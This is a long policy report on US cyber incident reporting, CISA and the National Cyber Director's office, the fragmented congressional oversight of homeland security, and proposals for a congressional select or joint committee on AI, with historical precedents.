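The proposed rule of April 2024 named no existing requirement that would qualify. The hospital's 60-day report comes too late, and the notice to bank regulators, though early enough, contains too little information. Unless the final rule is less strict or other agencies change their own rules, a law meant to simplify reporting will at first add another report.

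CISA has a reason to be strict, because accepting less detailed or slower reports would cause it to lose some of the information Congress wanted it to have. Regulators also generally cannot use the contents of a company's report to CISA to punish that company. If a bank examiner and CISA shared a single form, the examiner might therefore lose the use of some evidence.

The final rule is late. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), also from Wiley, notes that Congress gave CISA 18 months from the proposal to finish it, which meant the fall of 2025. CISA planned public meetings on the rule for March and April 2026, canceled them when Homeland Security's funding lapsed, and held them in June. Companies complained that the proposal covered too many organizations, about 316,000 by CISA's 2024 estimate, and would overwhelm CISA with reports of little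 value.

CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, and it was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The review can take up to 90 days, or until the end of December. More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and that will remain so until the rule takes effect.

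National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final text may therefore fit them better than the proposal did. Fein and colleagues expected any harmonization to be limited, because CISA had not committed to loosening its test of which reports are similar enough.

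### Why coordination stalled

The 2023 report made eight nonbinding recommendations, including a common definition of a reportable incident, a standard 72-hour deadline and a model form. The 2022 law directed the council to harmonize reporting but gave no agency additional regulatory power to do so. While the council was still at work, the SEC adopted its four-day rule, whose deadline and public disclosure requirement differ from those of most other agencies.

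The Office of the National Cyber Director could not have overruled the SEC, which is an independent commission with its own statute. In 2024 Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, introduced a bill to create a committee under the National Cyber Director that would bring in independent regulators and develop common requirements. Congress did not pass the bill.

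But GAO found that work on harmonization had also lapsed in places where officials could have continued it, so weak powers are only part of the explanation. The administration paused some of this work in March 2025 while it reviewed its predecessor's policy on critical infrastructure, and that review was still going on in June 2026. A voluntary forum of regulators led by the FCC had been inactive since late 2024. As of May 2026, Homeland Security had not reported what it had done about the council's eight recommendations.

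In September 2025 and again in June 2026, GAO also put questions to ONCD, the office that federal law makes responsible for coordinating this work, and got no answers. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the administration promised to streamline cyber rules, and Cairncross told an audience that month that reporting should make sense to industry and not be "overly burdensome", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). By July the White House had not published a plan for carrying out the strategy.

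### CISA after 2025

By mid-2025, nearly 1,000 CISA employees, about a third of the workforce, had left or were no longer on active duty, according to media reports cited in an August letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). The administration wanted to save money and argued that CISA had strayed from its mission, especially in its work on election misinformation.

In January 2026 Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, told a House committee that "we have the staff that we need", Cybersecurity Dive reported. By March a new acting director, Nick Andersen, was planning to hire more than 300 people.

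The Homeland Security shutdown made matters worse. Andersen testified that CISA had 1,000 vacancies and had furloughed about 60% of its workforce, according to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*. Six members of a team that hunts for hackers in networks had resigned in one day.

The White House's latest budget proposal would still have cut CISA by another $700 million, as the Brennan Center noted in June. That month, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House subcommittee that rebuilding the workforce would take roughly a year, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a director. In September, Andersen was still acting director, and CISA was preparing to hire about 250 people (Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). That would fill about a quarter of the vacancies Andersen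 had described.

The administration shrank CISA by a third, although the statute in which Congress made it the lead agency did not change. The government was also planning to send CISA many more reports while it was trying to replace the people who could read them. No public figures show how many attacks succeeded because of the cuts, and some of the people who left may have done work that CISA did not need.

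### Frazier's assessment

Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, published his essay on ONCD on June 2, 2026. He argues that AI models with strong hacking abilities are the kind of problem Congress created the office to handle, because they affect banks, power companies, the military and software makers at once. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not run the office, pushed hardest for an executive order on these models. *Politico* had reported that Bessent worried Cairncross was moving too slowly.

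Some of Frazier's criticism concerns Cairncross personally. Inglis and the second director, Harry Coker, had both held senior posts at the NSA. Cairncross came from political and management jobs and told senators he lacked a technical background in the field. Still, Inglis was among the cybersecurity professionals who endorsed him, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin.

Frazier's criticism of the office itself is more useful, because it would apply to any director. ONCD has 85 full-time positions, and the president's budget would keep them but cut the office's funding by $3 million. The office cannot direct other agencies' spending on cybersecurity. Neither Cairncross nor Bessent had advance notice when Trump called off the signing of the order in May.

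Frazier recommends hiring more technical experts, which the president could start without new legislation. Congress would then give the director "primary responsibility" in the White House for national cyber strategy and the lead in responding to new cyber risks. It would also let the office oversee cyber spending across agencies and make sure their rules do not conflict.

The model is the US trade representative. The State Department once led trade negotiations, but in 1962 Congress created a special representative because it thought foreign policy was influencing trade decisions too much. By the end of the 1970s the trade representative had primary responsibility for trade policy, and Frazier wants to borrow that wording.

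The trade example also shows that naming a lead official in statute guarantees little. In 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led trade talks with China, with the trade representative beside him, although the law still gave the trade representative the lead. A president who trusts a cabinet secretary more than the official Congress designated can usually give the secretary the work.

Trump signed the revived order on the day Frazier's essay appeared. The order requires consultation with ONCD on all five of its main tasks but puts ONCD in charge of none, which supports much of Frazier's argument. The wider dispute over model testing fits Frazier's account less well. ONCD had proposed a new evaluation center and reportedly helped to stop CAISI's public reports, so it was competing with other agencies in a dispute it might have been expected to settle. More power would have helped ONCD win,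 but it might have made other agencies even less willing to treat ONCD as a fair judge.

### What a coordinator achieved

ONCD did best at turning a broad strategy into a list of assignments. In July 2023, four months after the Biden administration published its national cybersecurity strategy, ONCD issued a plan with 69 tasks, each with a responsible agency and a deadline. In May 2024, it reported that agencies had finished 33 of the 36 tasks due by then. ONCD did the counting itself, and some tasks only required an agency to publish a document. But anyone could look up which agency was late, which had been much harder under the old coordinators.

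Congress also made the office harder to abolish by establishing it in statute. A national security adviser eliminated the coordinator's post in 2018, while ONCD survived a change of president and party. Trump nominated a director, and his administration's strategy gave the office work to do. But the statute did not ensure that the White House would keep publishing assignments and deadlines, and the 2026 strategy came out without them.

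Incident reporting was harder because agencies had to give something up, whereas an agency can accept a deadline for a new project without losing authority. If the SEC dropped its four-day rule in favor of CISA's form, it would lose a public disclosure it considers important to investors. ONCD could ask the SEC to do that, but only the SEC, Congress or a court could change the rule.

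## Homeland security: agencies merged, committees left alone

Congress left most agencies' cybersecurity powers in place and added a coordinator above the agencies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it changed domestic security more drastically, merging 22 agencies into one department. But it kept most of the congressional committees that oversaw those agencies.

### Twenty-two agencies and 88 overseers

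President George W. Bush first tried a small White House office, but many observers doubted that it had enough authority over the agencies. He changed course in June 2002 and signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25. The agencies had until March 1, 2003 to move into the new Department of Homeland Security, according to *The Department of Homeland Security*, a primer for congressional staff (Painter, 2023). The Coast Guard came from the Transportation Department, the Border Patrol from Justice and the Secret Service from the Treasury.

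In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. In *Unity of Effort in the Congress*, a section of its final report, the commission called for a single main overseer in each chamber, with the department answering to no more than one authorizing committee and one appropriations subcommittee per chamber. The commission expected resistance because members care about their committee seats nearly as much as about how their districts are drawn.

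The House and Senate appropriations committees had already reorganized, each creating a homeland security subcommittee in early 2003. That was relatively easy because the work stayed within the same two committees, whereas authorizing committees would have had to give up jurisdiction to one another.

### How the chairs kept their subjects

A group of 22 senators proposed taking jurisdiction from nine committees and giving it to the Governmental Affairs Committee. After four days of debate in October 2004, the Senate added "Homeland Security" to the committee's name but withheld jurisdiction over much of the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Summary* of the resolution lists exceptions including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, airport security and the main immigration agencies. Painter quotes a press account that called the debate "a public mugging" of the committee.

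The House first created a temporary select committee on homeland security, with 50 members, in January 2003. Its members included the chairs of the Judiciary, Transportation, Science and Intelligence committees, all of which stood to lose jurisdiction to a permanent committee. The select committee still recommended making itself permanent, and the House created a standing Homeland Security Committee in January 2005.

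The chairs protected their subjects in the fine print. David Dreier, who chaired the Rules Committee, put a guide to dividing future bills into the Congressional Record (2005). It covers ten existing committees, and these are some of the main divisions:

| Subject | New committee | Existing committee |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters | Preparing for terrorism | Transportation: preparing for disasters of any cause |
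| Immigration | Borders and ports of entry | Judiciary: immigration policy, enforcement elsewhere |
| Customs | Most customs work | Ways and Means: customs revenue |
| Travel | Transportation security | Transportation: safety, most Coast Guard matters |
| Emergency workers | Aid to all of them together | Energy and Commerce and others: particular groups, such as ambulance crews |
| Vital industries | Plans covering all of them | Whichever committee handles the industry |

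A bill to prepare the department for a terrorist attack on a dam would therefore go to the new committee, while a bill to prepare it for dam failures in general would go to Transportation. Emergency workers would do much the same job in either case.

In *Homeland Security and House Committees*, Koempel and Schneider (2005) tracked how the House applied the guide in its first five months. The new committee received 50 of the bills they studied, but another committee had the primary role on 19 of those. Koempel and Schneider found little open conflict.

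The arrangement worked less well for a bill covering the whole department. When the new committee finished its first authorization bill in 2005, the House sent it to seven other committees. In its report, *Department of Homeland Security Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2006* (2005), the House Judiciary Committee proposed replacing the bill's entire text. The House passed a version that May, but the Senate never passed one.

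Nine years later, the Homeland Security Committee still had primary jurisdiction over only two of the department's seven operating agencies, according to its chair (*Statement from Congressman Michael T. McCaul*, 2014).

### How many overseers, and at what cost

Later counts of the department's overseers were mostly higher than 88. The Heritage Foundation's *Politics Over Security* put the number at 108 in 2012. The Annenberg Public Policy Center counted 92 committees and subcommittees, plus 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups, for the Congress of 2011 and 2012. Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* (2021) reports more than 90.

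These totals of about a hundred overstate how many separate bodies oversee the department, because they count each subcommittee separately from its parent committee and include caucuses, which have no jurisdiction. Even so, the Atlantic Council (2020) found that more than eleven major House committees and nine Senate committees had some authority over the department. The Defense Department, with a budget ten times as large, had 36 overseeing committees and subcommittees.

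According to the *Task Force Report on Streamlining and Consolidating Congressional Oversight* (2013), by the Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands and the Aspen Institute, more than 100 committees and subcommittees claimed jurisdiction over the Department of Homeland Security in 2011 and 2012. However, 28 committees, caucuses and commissions were involved in the department's hearings. The lower number may combine subcommittees with their parent committees.

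| | 2009 | 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 166 | 289 |
| Witnesses | 232 | More than 400 |
| Briefings | More than 2,000 | More than 4,300, including other meetings |

The second column covers two years, so the department averaged about 145 hearings a year, somewhat fewer than in 2009.

Letters that McCaul submitted with his statement put the staff time spent answering Congress in 2009 at about 66 work-years. Critics of the system often cite this figure, but it is small for a department that already had more than 180,000 employees in 2005, equal to the time of about one employee in 2,700. The burden was heavier at the top because secretaries and agency heads have to prepare for hearings themselves. Jeh Johnson, secretary in 2014, said that answering to 108 committees and subcommittees took "a lot of time" away from the department's main mission.

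A single committee would not have saved all 66 work-years, since it would have asked many of the same questions. The task force made a rough comparison with the Department of Veterans Affairs, which was about the same size and had two main committees. In 2007 and 2008, Veterans Affairs officials testified at half as many hearings as Homeland Security officials and gave less than a tenth as many briefings. But Congress probably had less to ask them about, because Veterans Affairs does not guard borders or screen airline passengers.

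Critics also point out that Congress has not passed a comprehensive authorization bill for the department since creating it in 2002. Such a bill would let Congress revise the department's structure and set its priorities. In 2017 the House chairs signed an agreement to coordinate their work and the House passed a bill, but the Senate did not. Divided jurisdiction probably contributed, since the two chambers also divide oversight of the department differently, which makes it harder to negotiate a shared text.

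Still, a missing authorization bill is weak evidence on its own. Congress passed no full authorization for the State Department between 2002 and 2016, even though that department has one main committee in each chamber. Congress has also kept funding Homeland Security and has changed parts of the law that governs it, for instance to create CISA.

The task force also claimed that divided oversight left the country more exposed to threats from small boats and aircraft, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its evidence was mainly the experience of its own members. They included former department officials, who knew the burden firsthand but had a reason to want fewer overseers.

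One incident supports the concern that Congress loses control when it divides oversight. In November 2012 the head of the Transportation Security Administration refused to testify before the House aviation subcommittee, saying it had no jurisdiction over the agency. The department's inspector general sent a witness to the same hearing. An agency with one clear overseer could not have used that excuse. The incident also fits Clinton and colleagues' finding that the president tends to have more influence over agencies that more committees oversee.

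### The case for many committees

The chairs who opposed a permanent committee had stronger arguments than protecting their own jurisdiction. At a March 2004 hearing, published as the House Select Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Jurisdiction* (2004), Joe Barton of Energy and Commerce used nuclear plants as an example. A plant needs protection from both terrorists and angry former employees, and Barton saw no sensible way to assign those threats to different committees. He thought a staff member in the Speaker's office could coordinate Congress's requests to the department more cheaply than a new committee could.

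John Dingell, the senior Democrat on Barton's committee, warned that a single committee would develop "an excessively cozy relationship" with the department. He pointed out that before September 11 the intelligence agencies had reported only to the Intelligence Committee and the FBI only to Judiciary. Neither arrangement had prevented the failures Congress was now trying to fix.

The 9/11 Commission instead concluded from the same history that the intelligence committees had lacked power and expertise, and it wanted to strengthen them. Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, told the task force that having one authorizing committee in each chamber had given Congress considerable influence over defense policy. A single overseer may therefore be strict or friendly, depending on its powers and members.

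The Judiciary Committee's work on immigration is the best evidence that a committee's expertise matters. In July 2002 Hesham Hedayet, an immigrant who had applied for asylum, killed two people at Los Angeles International Airport. The committee asked for his file and found that he had told immigration officials his home country suspected him of terrorism, and that they had not investigated. The attorney general then ordered a review of all asylum files for similar cases. A new committee might not have known to ask for the file, though it could have hired people who did.

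James Oberstar, the senior Democrat on the Transportation Committee, supported a permanent homeland security committee but objected to giving it other committees' subjects. He expected the new committee to need years to match their expertise. That is a good argument for transferring those subjects slowly, but a weaker one for keeping the old division indefinitely.

Dreier defended the final arrangement as "a system of purposeful redundancy" in which committees would compete and nothing would be overlooked. But when the department's intelligence office circulated reports on journalists to law enforcement officers deployed in Portland, Oregon, in 2020, Congress provided little oversight, according to Good Authority. With so many committees involved, each could assume that the problem was another's responsibility.

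### A proposal for cybersecurity committees

Congress had a similar problem with cybersecurity. The task force reported in 2013 that five committees had recently called in Homeland Security officials for almost a dozen cybersecurity hearings in less than a year, but Congress had still not passed a comprehensive bill.

In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed a permanent select committee on cybersecurity in each chamber, modeled on the intelligence committees and with specialist staff. The committees would provide "integrated oversight" of work spread across the government, according to MeriTalk's *Cyber Solarium Report Calls for Tougher Deterrence, Stronger CISA, Busy Congress*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* noted that the change would probably require reorganizing the existing committees.

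Mike Gallagher, one of the commission's leaders, compared the idea in The Washington Times (2021) to the creation of the House Homeland Security Committee. The comparison was less encouraging than he intended, because the older committees had kept so much of their jurisdiction over homeland security.

Congress did not create the cybersecurity committees. CyberScoop later reported that 42 of the commission's 116 recommendations were fully in place and 36 more were close. Only the proposal for select committees faced "significant barriers," including "significant pushback." The report does not name the opponents, but the existing committees had the most to lose.

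Other proposals had an easier route through the annual defense bill. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2020, a member of the Armed Services Committee said the committee had put 11 of the commission's recommendations in its version of the bill. Senators added others on the floor because they fell outside the committee's jurisdiction. The proposal for a National Cyber Director, for example, took no subjects away from any committee chair. A new committee normally requires a change in a chamber's rules, so its supporters have to confront the chairs.

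Lawfare's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's Mandate to Fix Congressional Oversight* suggested a temporary select committee that would coordinate the existing committees and produce reports or draft laws by a deadline. Existing chairs would have had less reason to fear it because it was temporary.

### One chair and an expired law

Concentrating jurisdiction in one committee is also risky, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 illustrates. The law protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust cases, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or one another. It expired on September 30, 2025, and a stopgap funding law revived it that November. Congress has since extended it only for short periods.

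A long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support from both parties. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved one through 2035, although the full House had not voted on it by October 2026. In the Senate, the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee has jurisdiction over the bill, and its Republican chair, Rand Paul, has blocked it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul canceled a 2025 committee meeting that was expected to take up the renewal.

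Paul wants to add a ban on the government pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, and objects to CISA's past efforts to influence what the companies removed. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul is confusing the agency with the law that shares its acronym. The bill is stalled because Paul, who chairs the only committee that has it, will not let it through, not because committees are fighting over jurisdiction.

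The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share information about cyber threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. But the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from taking part, and the dispute has distracted Congress from other cybersecurity work. Daniel also wants lawmakers to update the law for AI to cover, for example, attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers.

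The latest extension of the cyber information-sharing law runs until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Business groups are asking Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the defense bill, but the standoff continued into November (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Peters is retiring, and the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, has co-sponsored a renewal through 2035.

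## A single congressional committee for AI

Congress never created the cybersecurity committees that the Solarium Commission proposed, but since February 2025 at least seven members have called for a similar committee for AI. Most have said more about hearings and subpoenas than about whether the committee could report bills. A committee without that power can only recommend legislation to other committees.

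### The proposals

| Sponsor | Committee | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Obernolte (Republican, 2025) | House select | Would start bills that existing committees could still handle |
| Representatives Foster and Lieu (Democrats, 2026) | House select | Subpoena power |
| Senator Gallego (Democrat, 2026) | Senate select | Subpoena power, leaders from both parties, recommendations for laws |
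| Senator Luján (Democrat, 2026) | Senate select | Members from both parties, coordination of AI policy |
| Senator Hickenlooper (Democrat, 2026) | Senate select | Would work alongside existing committees |
| Senator Van Hollen (Democrat, 2026) | Joint | Members from both chambers |
| Center for American Progress | Joint select | Focus on AI that automates AI research |

Republicans were among the early supporters. Mike Waltz, then a House member from Florida, wanted a "very small" committee of the members who best understood AI, drawn from different jurisdictions, according to MeriTalk. Jay Obernolte took up the idea in February 2025, after the House task force on AI finished its report. He told Axios that existing committees were resisting because they thought he wanted "to steal their jurisdiction away". Obernolte denied this and said he did not mind if a bill later went to two or three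 of them, as long as the House had a "nucleus" to get it started. He had not settled the details and was also open to a working group or another task force, according to FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI* (2025). The House did not create the committee.

Interest in a single committee returned in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could destroy humanity. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona cited the resignation when he asked the Senate's party leaders for a committee that would start with the new Congress. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* lists the committee's proposed subjects, including national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections and energy. Nearly every Senate committee that now deals with AI has a claim to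 at least one of them.

On September 29, Gallego introduced a resolution to create the committee, according to Targeted News Service. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a similar committee the same day, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with AI (Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado was more tentative in a November letter. He asked the candidates for majority leader to "consider" a select committee that would complement the existing ones and keep a "constant spotlight" on AI. He did not specify the committee's powers.

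The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, proposes a committee with a narrower focus on the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. No standing committee has much history with that subject, so a committee limited to it would take less jurisdiction from the others. But the commerce committees would still claim jurisdiction over any law on the subject, because it would regulate companies in interstate commerce.

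### Whether it could report bills

Gallego's office asked for subpoena power and "actionable legislative recommendations", but did not mention power to report bills. In a November interview, Gallego said a single select committee could write laws within six months, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). A committee that only makes recommendations could draft a law in that time, but other committees would have to advance it.

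Suppose a Senate select committee writes a bill on testing frontier models. If the committee lacks the authority to report bills, one of its members has to introduce the bill, and the Senate will probably refer it to the Commerce Committee, whose chair can rewrite it or leave it off the schedule. If the select committee has that authority, it can send the bill to the full Senate itself.

Party leaders can sometimes bypass a standing committee. The Senate has a procedure for putting a bill directly on its calendar, and House leaders can use the Rules Committee to bring up a bill that no other committee has reported. A select committee without power over bills could therefore still get a law passed if the leaders liked its draft, but so could any other group of members.

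Obernolte's FRONTIER Act is a fair test of the nucleus idea. He and Lori Trahan wrote the bill without a select committee and accepted referral to two standing committees, and it stalled in Energy and Commerce. A select committee might have won the bill more support beforehand, but if that committee could not report the bill, Brett Guthrie would still have decided whether Energy and Commerce voted on it.

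### The objections

The committees that would lose the most authority have the most obvious reason to object. A Senate committee with its own power over AI bills would take work from the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs and Maria Cantwell is in line to lead. Gallego has also complained that a tax committee handles part of technology policy. That committee is Finance, where Ron Wyden of Oregon is the senior Democrat.

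*Politico* reported in September that House Democrats were preparing for a select committee in case they won the majority. LaCasse (2026) summarizes the report in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* and notes that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI could be hard to win over. They waited four years to regain control of their committees and may not want to give up one of the most prominent subjects on the agenda.

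Obernolte and Hickenlooper answer the objection about jurisdiction by promising to leave the existing committees' powers alone. That makes a new committee easier to create, but the chairs of the existing committees can still block its bills. To speed up legislation, a sponsor has to take some power from those chairs or persuade party leaders to overrule them.

The existing committees can also argue that Congress has studied AI enough. Nextgov's *House forms new task force to tackle AI* (2024) reported that the House task force had already set out to produce policy proposals. Ted Lieu has promised that the House Democrats' commission will have a framework ready for Hakeem Jeffries by the end of 2026, according to the Miami Herald. A third group that could only recommend laws would repeat much of this work. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who is leading the House effort with Lieu, told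 *Politico* that AI is often the first thing voters raise with him and that Congress should not "sit on the sidelines".

With subpoena power, which the task force lacked, a select committee could demand a developer's test results or the White House documents on model testing that officials have refused to release. But *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats will have subpoena power through the existing committees anyway when Congress convenes on January 3. Three House committees had already arranged a joint interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang for December 1. One of them, the select committee on competition with China, cannot report bills either.

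The case for a specialist investigator is stronger when nobody is clearly responsible for an incident. In September Senator Josh Hawley, acting for a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions about its part in a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The subcommittee had a reasonable claim to the subject, but a committee with its own AI staff would probably have been better placed to investigate how a model test led to an attack.

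### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once gave a joint committee control over legislation on a new technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine House members. Both chambers had to send it any bill mainly about atomic energy, and the committee could report bills to either chamber. The act also required the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear program, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

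Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, in *Government of the Atom* (1963), judged the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. As its chair, Brien McMahon pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee wrote the 1954 law that let private companies own reactors. In 1957 it persuaded Congress to cap the industry's liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, with the government covering up to $500 million of that.

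Critics accused the committee of promoting the industry it was supposed to oversee. The liability cap in the 1957 law supports the accusation, but that law also required the government to publish the reports of its reactor safety advisers. In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission allowed construction of a reactor near Detroit despite its advisers' doubts and withheld their report. Clinton Anderson, then the joint committee's chair, objected publicly.

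By the early 1970s, much of the pressure on the nuclear program came from outside Congress. In 1971, in a case brought by environmental groups and local residents, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had not properly considered the environmental effects of nuclear plants. The congressional committee overseeing the program had spent 25 years helping to build the industry and was not well placed to raise the same questions.

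The committee lost the main agency it oversaw when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. John Pastore, the committee's last chair, retired in 1976, and several other members left Congress around the same time. In early 1977 the House and the Senate each moved the committee's jurisdiction to their standing committees, and Congress formally abolished the committee later that year. The 1946 statute gave the committee little protection because each chamber controls its own rules.

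Van Hollen's proposal and the Center for American Progress plan would each create a committee similar in form to this one. It would have similar power only if both chambers also referred their AI bills to it. That would help because the House and Senate divide AI among their committees differently, and a joint committee could write one text for both.

AI would be much harder to assign to one committee than atomic energy was. In 1946 the government owned the country's nuclear materials and one agency ran the program, so it was usually clear which bills belonged to the joint committee. It would be less clear with AI, since a bill on hiring software could be mainly about AI or mainly about employment. Private companies also hold most of the important information about frontier models, so requiring an agency to keep the committee informed would be less useful than it was in 1946.

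### The intelligence committees

Until the mid-1970s, a few senior members of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees oversaw the CIA, usually without asking many questions. In 1975 the Senate created a temporary select committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, to investigate the intelligence agencies. It could issue subpoenas but not report bills. The Church committee found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and that the NSA had collected Americans' telegrams for decades.

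The Senate set up its permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in May 1976, by a vote of 72 to 22, and the House created its own in July 1977. Both could report bills, so the Church committee is the best precedent for a temporary AI committee whose only power is to issue subpoenas. The Church committee had a lasting effect because it uncovered serious abuses that existing committees had missed or ignored. An AI committee that found nothing comparable would have less influence.

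The Senate made the new committee easier for the old ones to accept by reserving eight of its original fifteen seats for members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary, two from each. It also let other committees spend up to 30 days on bills that touched their subjects, except bills about the CIA. The committee's vice chair comes from the minority party, which is close to the shared leadership Gallego wants.

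The intelligence committees did reduce the number of overseers in one important area, covert operations. By the late 1970s, presidents had to tell eight committees about these operations. A 1980 law cut that to the two intelligence committees. The committees also began writing an annual bill that authorizes the intelligence agencies' activities, which gave them regular influence over agencies that had rarely had to explain themselves.

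The congressional intelligence committees have a mixed record as overseers. In 2014 the Senate committee published a harsh summary of its investigation into the CIA's treatment of prisoners. But the committees had known for years that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk before Edward Snowden revealed it to the public in 2013. Members of an AI committee could likewise learn of a problem from classified tests of frontier models and be unable to discuss it publicly.

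Appropriators also kept control of the intelligence agencies' money. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission proposed either a joint committee modeled on the one for atomic energy or a single committee in each chamber that could both authorize and fund the agencies, but Congress adopted neither proposal.

The intelligence committees have lasted about fifty years, partly because they have a fixed group of agencies to oversee and a bill to write almost every year. A Senate committee on AI could copy the reserved seats and the 30-day reviews fairly easily. But it would have no agency of its own to oversee unless Congress also created one or moved CAISI out of the Commerce Committee's jurisdiction.

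### The global warming committee

House Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed a select committee on energy and global warming in January 2007, shortly after Democrats won control of Congress. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". Pelosi and Dingell compromised, and in March the House created a committee that could investigate and make recommendations but could not take up bills.

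Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, chaired the committee. It held dozens of hearings, and in April 2008 it voted to subpoena the Environmental Protection Agency for documents on greenhouse gases. It helped keep climate change in the news, but a climate bill still had to go through Dingell's committee.

The more important change came in November 2008, when House Democrats voted 137 to 122 to replace Dingell with Henry Waxman, a Californian who wanted stronger climate laws. Waxman and Markey then wrote a bill to limit emissions. Markey could do this because he also chaired an Energy and Commerce subcommittee, which had the power over bills that his select committee lacked. The House passed the bill 219 to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

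Republicans won the House in 2010 and let the select committee expire in January 2011. A House select committee ends with each two-year Congress unless the next House renews it, so a new majority can drop it without voting to abolish it. Democrats created a similar climate committee in 2019, and Republicans ended it in 2023.

This is the closest precedent for Obernolte's plan, and for the House Democrats' plan if their committee gets subpoena power but no power over bills. It suggests that replacing Guthrie with Frank Pallone as chair of Energy and Commerce may matter more for AI legislation than creating a new committee would. It also suggests that any select committee should be made up of members who already have influence on the standing committees, such as Trahan, who sits on Energy and Commerce.

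The House used a faster model in 1977, when President Carter sent Congress a large energy plan. Speaker Tip O'Neill divided the plan among five standing committees and gave them a July deadline. A temporary committee then combined their work and proposed amendments. The standing committees kept jurisdiction over their subjects, but the deadline kept them from stalling the bill. The House passed the whole package on August 5, less than four months after Carter presented it.

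O'Neill's method would suit Obernolte's nucleus well because it has one committee assemble the bill and limits how long each chair can keep it. House rules still allow the Speaker to appoint such a committee with the House's approval. But the method cannot force the Senate to act. The Senate broke Carter's plan into separate bills, and Congress did not finish work on them until October 1978.

### What would have to happen in January

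The House can create a select committee by majority vote, either in the rules it adopts on its first day or in a later resolution. In September, Jeffries, whom Democrats have chosen as the next Speaker, was reportedly open to creating one. He would have to decide how hard to fight incoming committee chairs whose support he needs for the rest of the party's agenda.

Senators can filibuster a resolution to create a committee, so Democrats would need some Republican votes. Gallego and Luján have both called for a bipartisan committee, which should help win those votes. Hickenlooper's letter may not help, because in it he recommends the committee partly as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". A joint committee would need the agreement of both chambers, and also the president's signature if Congress created it by statute, as it did with the joint committee on atomic energy.

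Senate Democrats were still debating in late November how to limit AI quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported on a less ambitious step, a bipartisan AI caucus. Members can form a caucus without taking authority from a committee chair, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas or report bills.

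## A coordinating office or a lead office for AI

A new committee would change who writes AI laws in Congress, while most of the frontier-AI bills of 2026 would put one cabinet department in charge of carrying them out and give it legal power over developers. That department's role would differ from that of the National Cyber Director's office, which coordinates other agencies and has no power over companies.

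### What each kind of office can fix

A coordinating office can complain to OMB or the president if an agency ignores it, while a lead office can seek a fine or a court order against a company that ignores it. Coordination therefore helps when agencies already have the powers they need but use them in conflicting ways, and a lead office helps when no agency has those powers.

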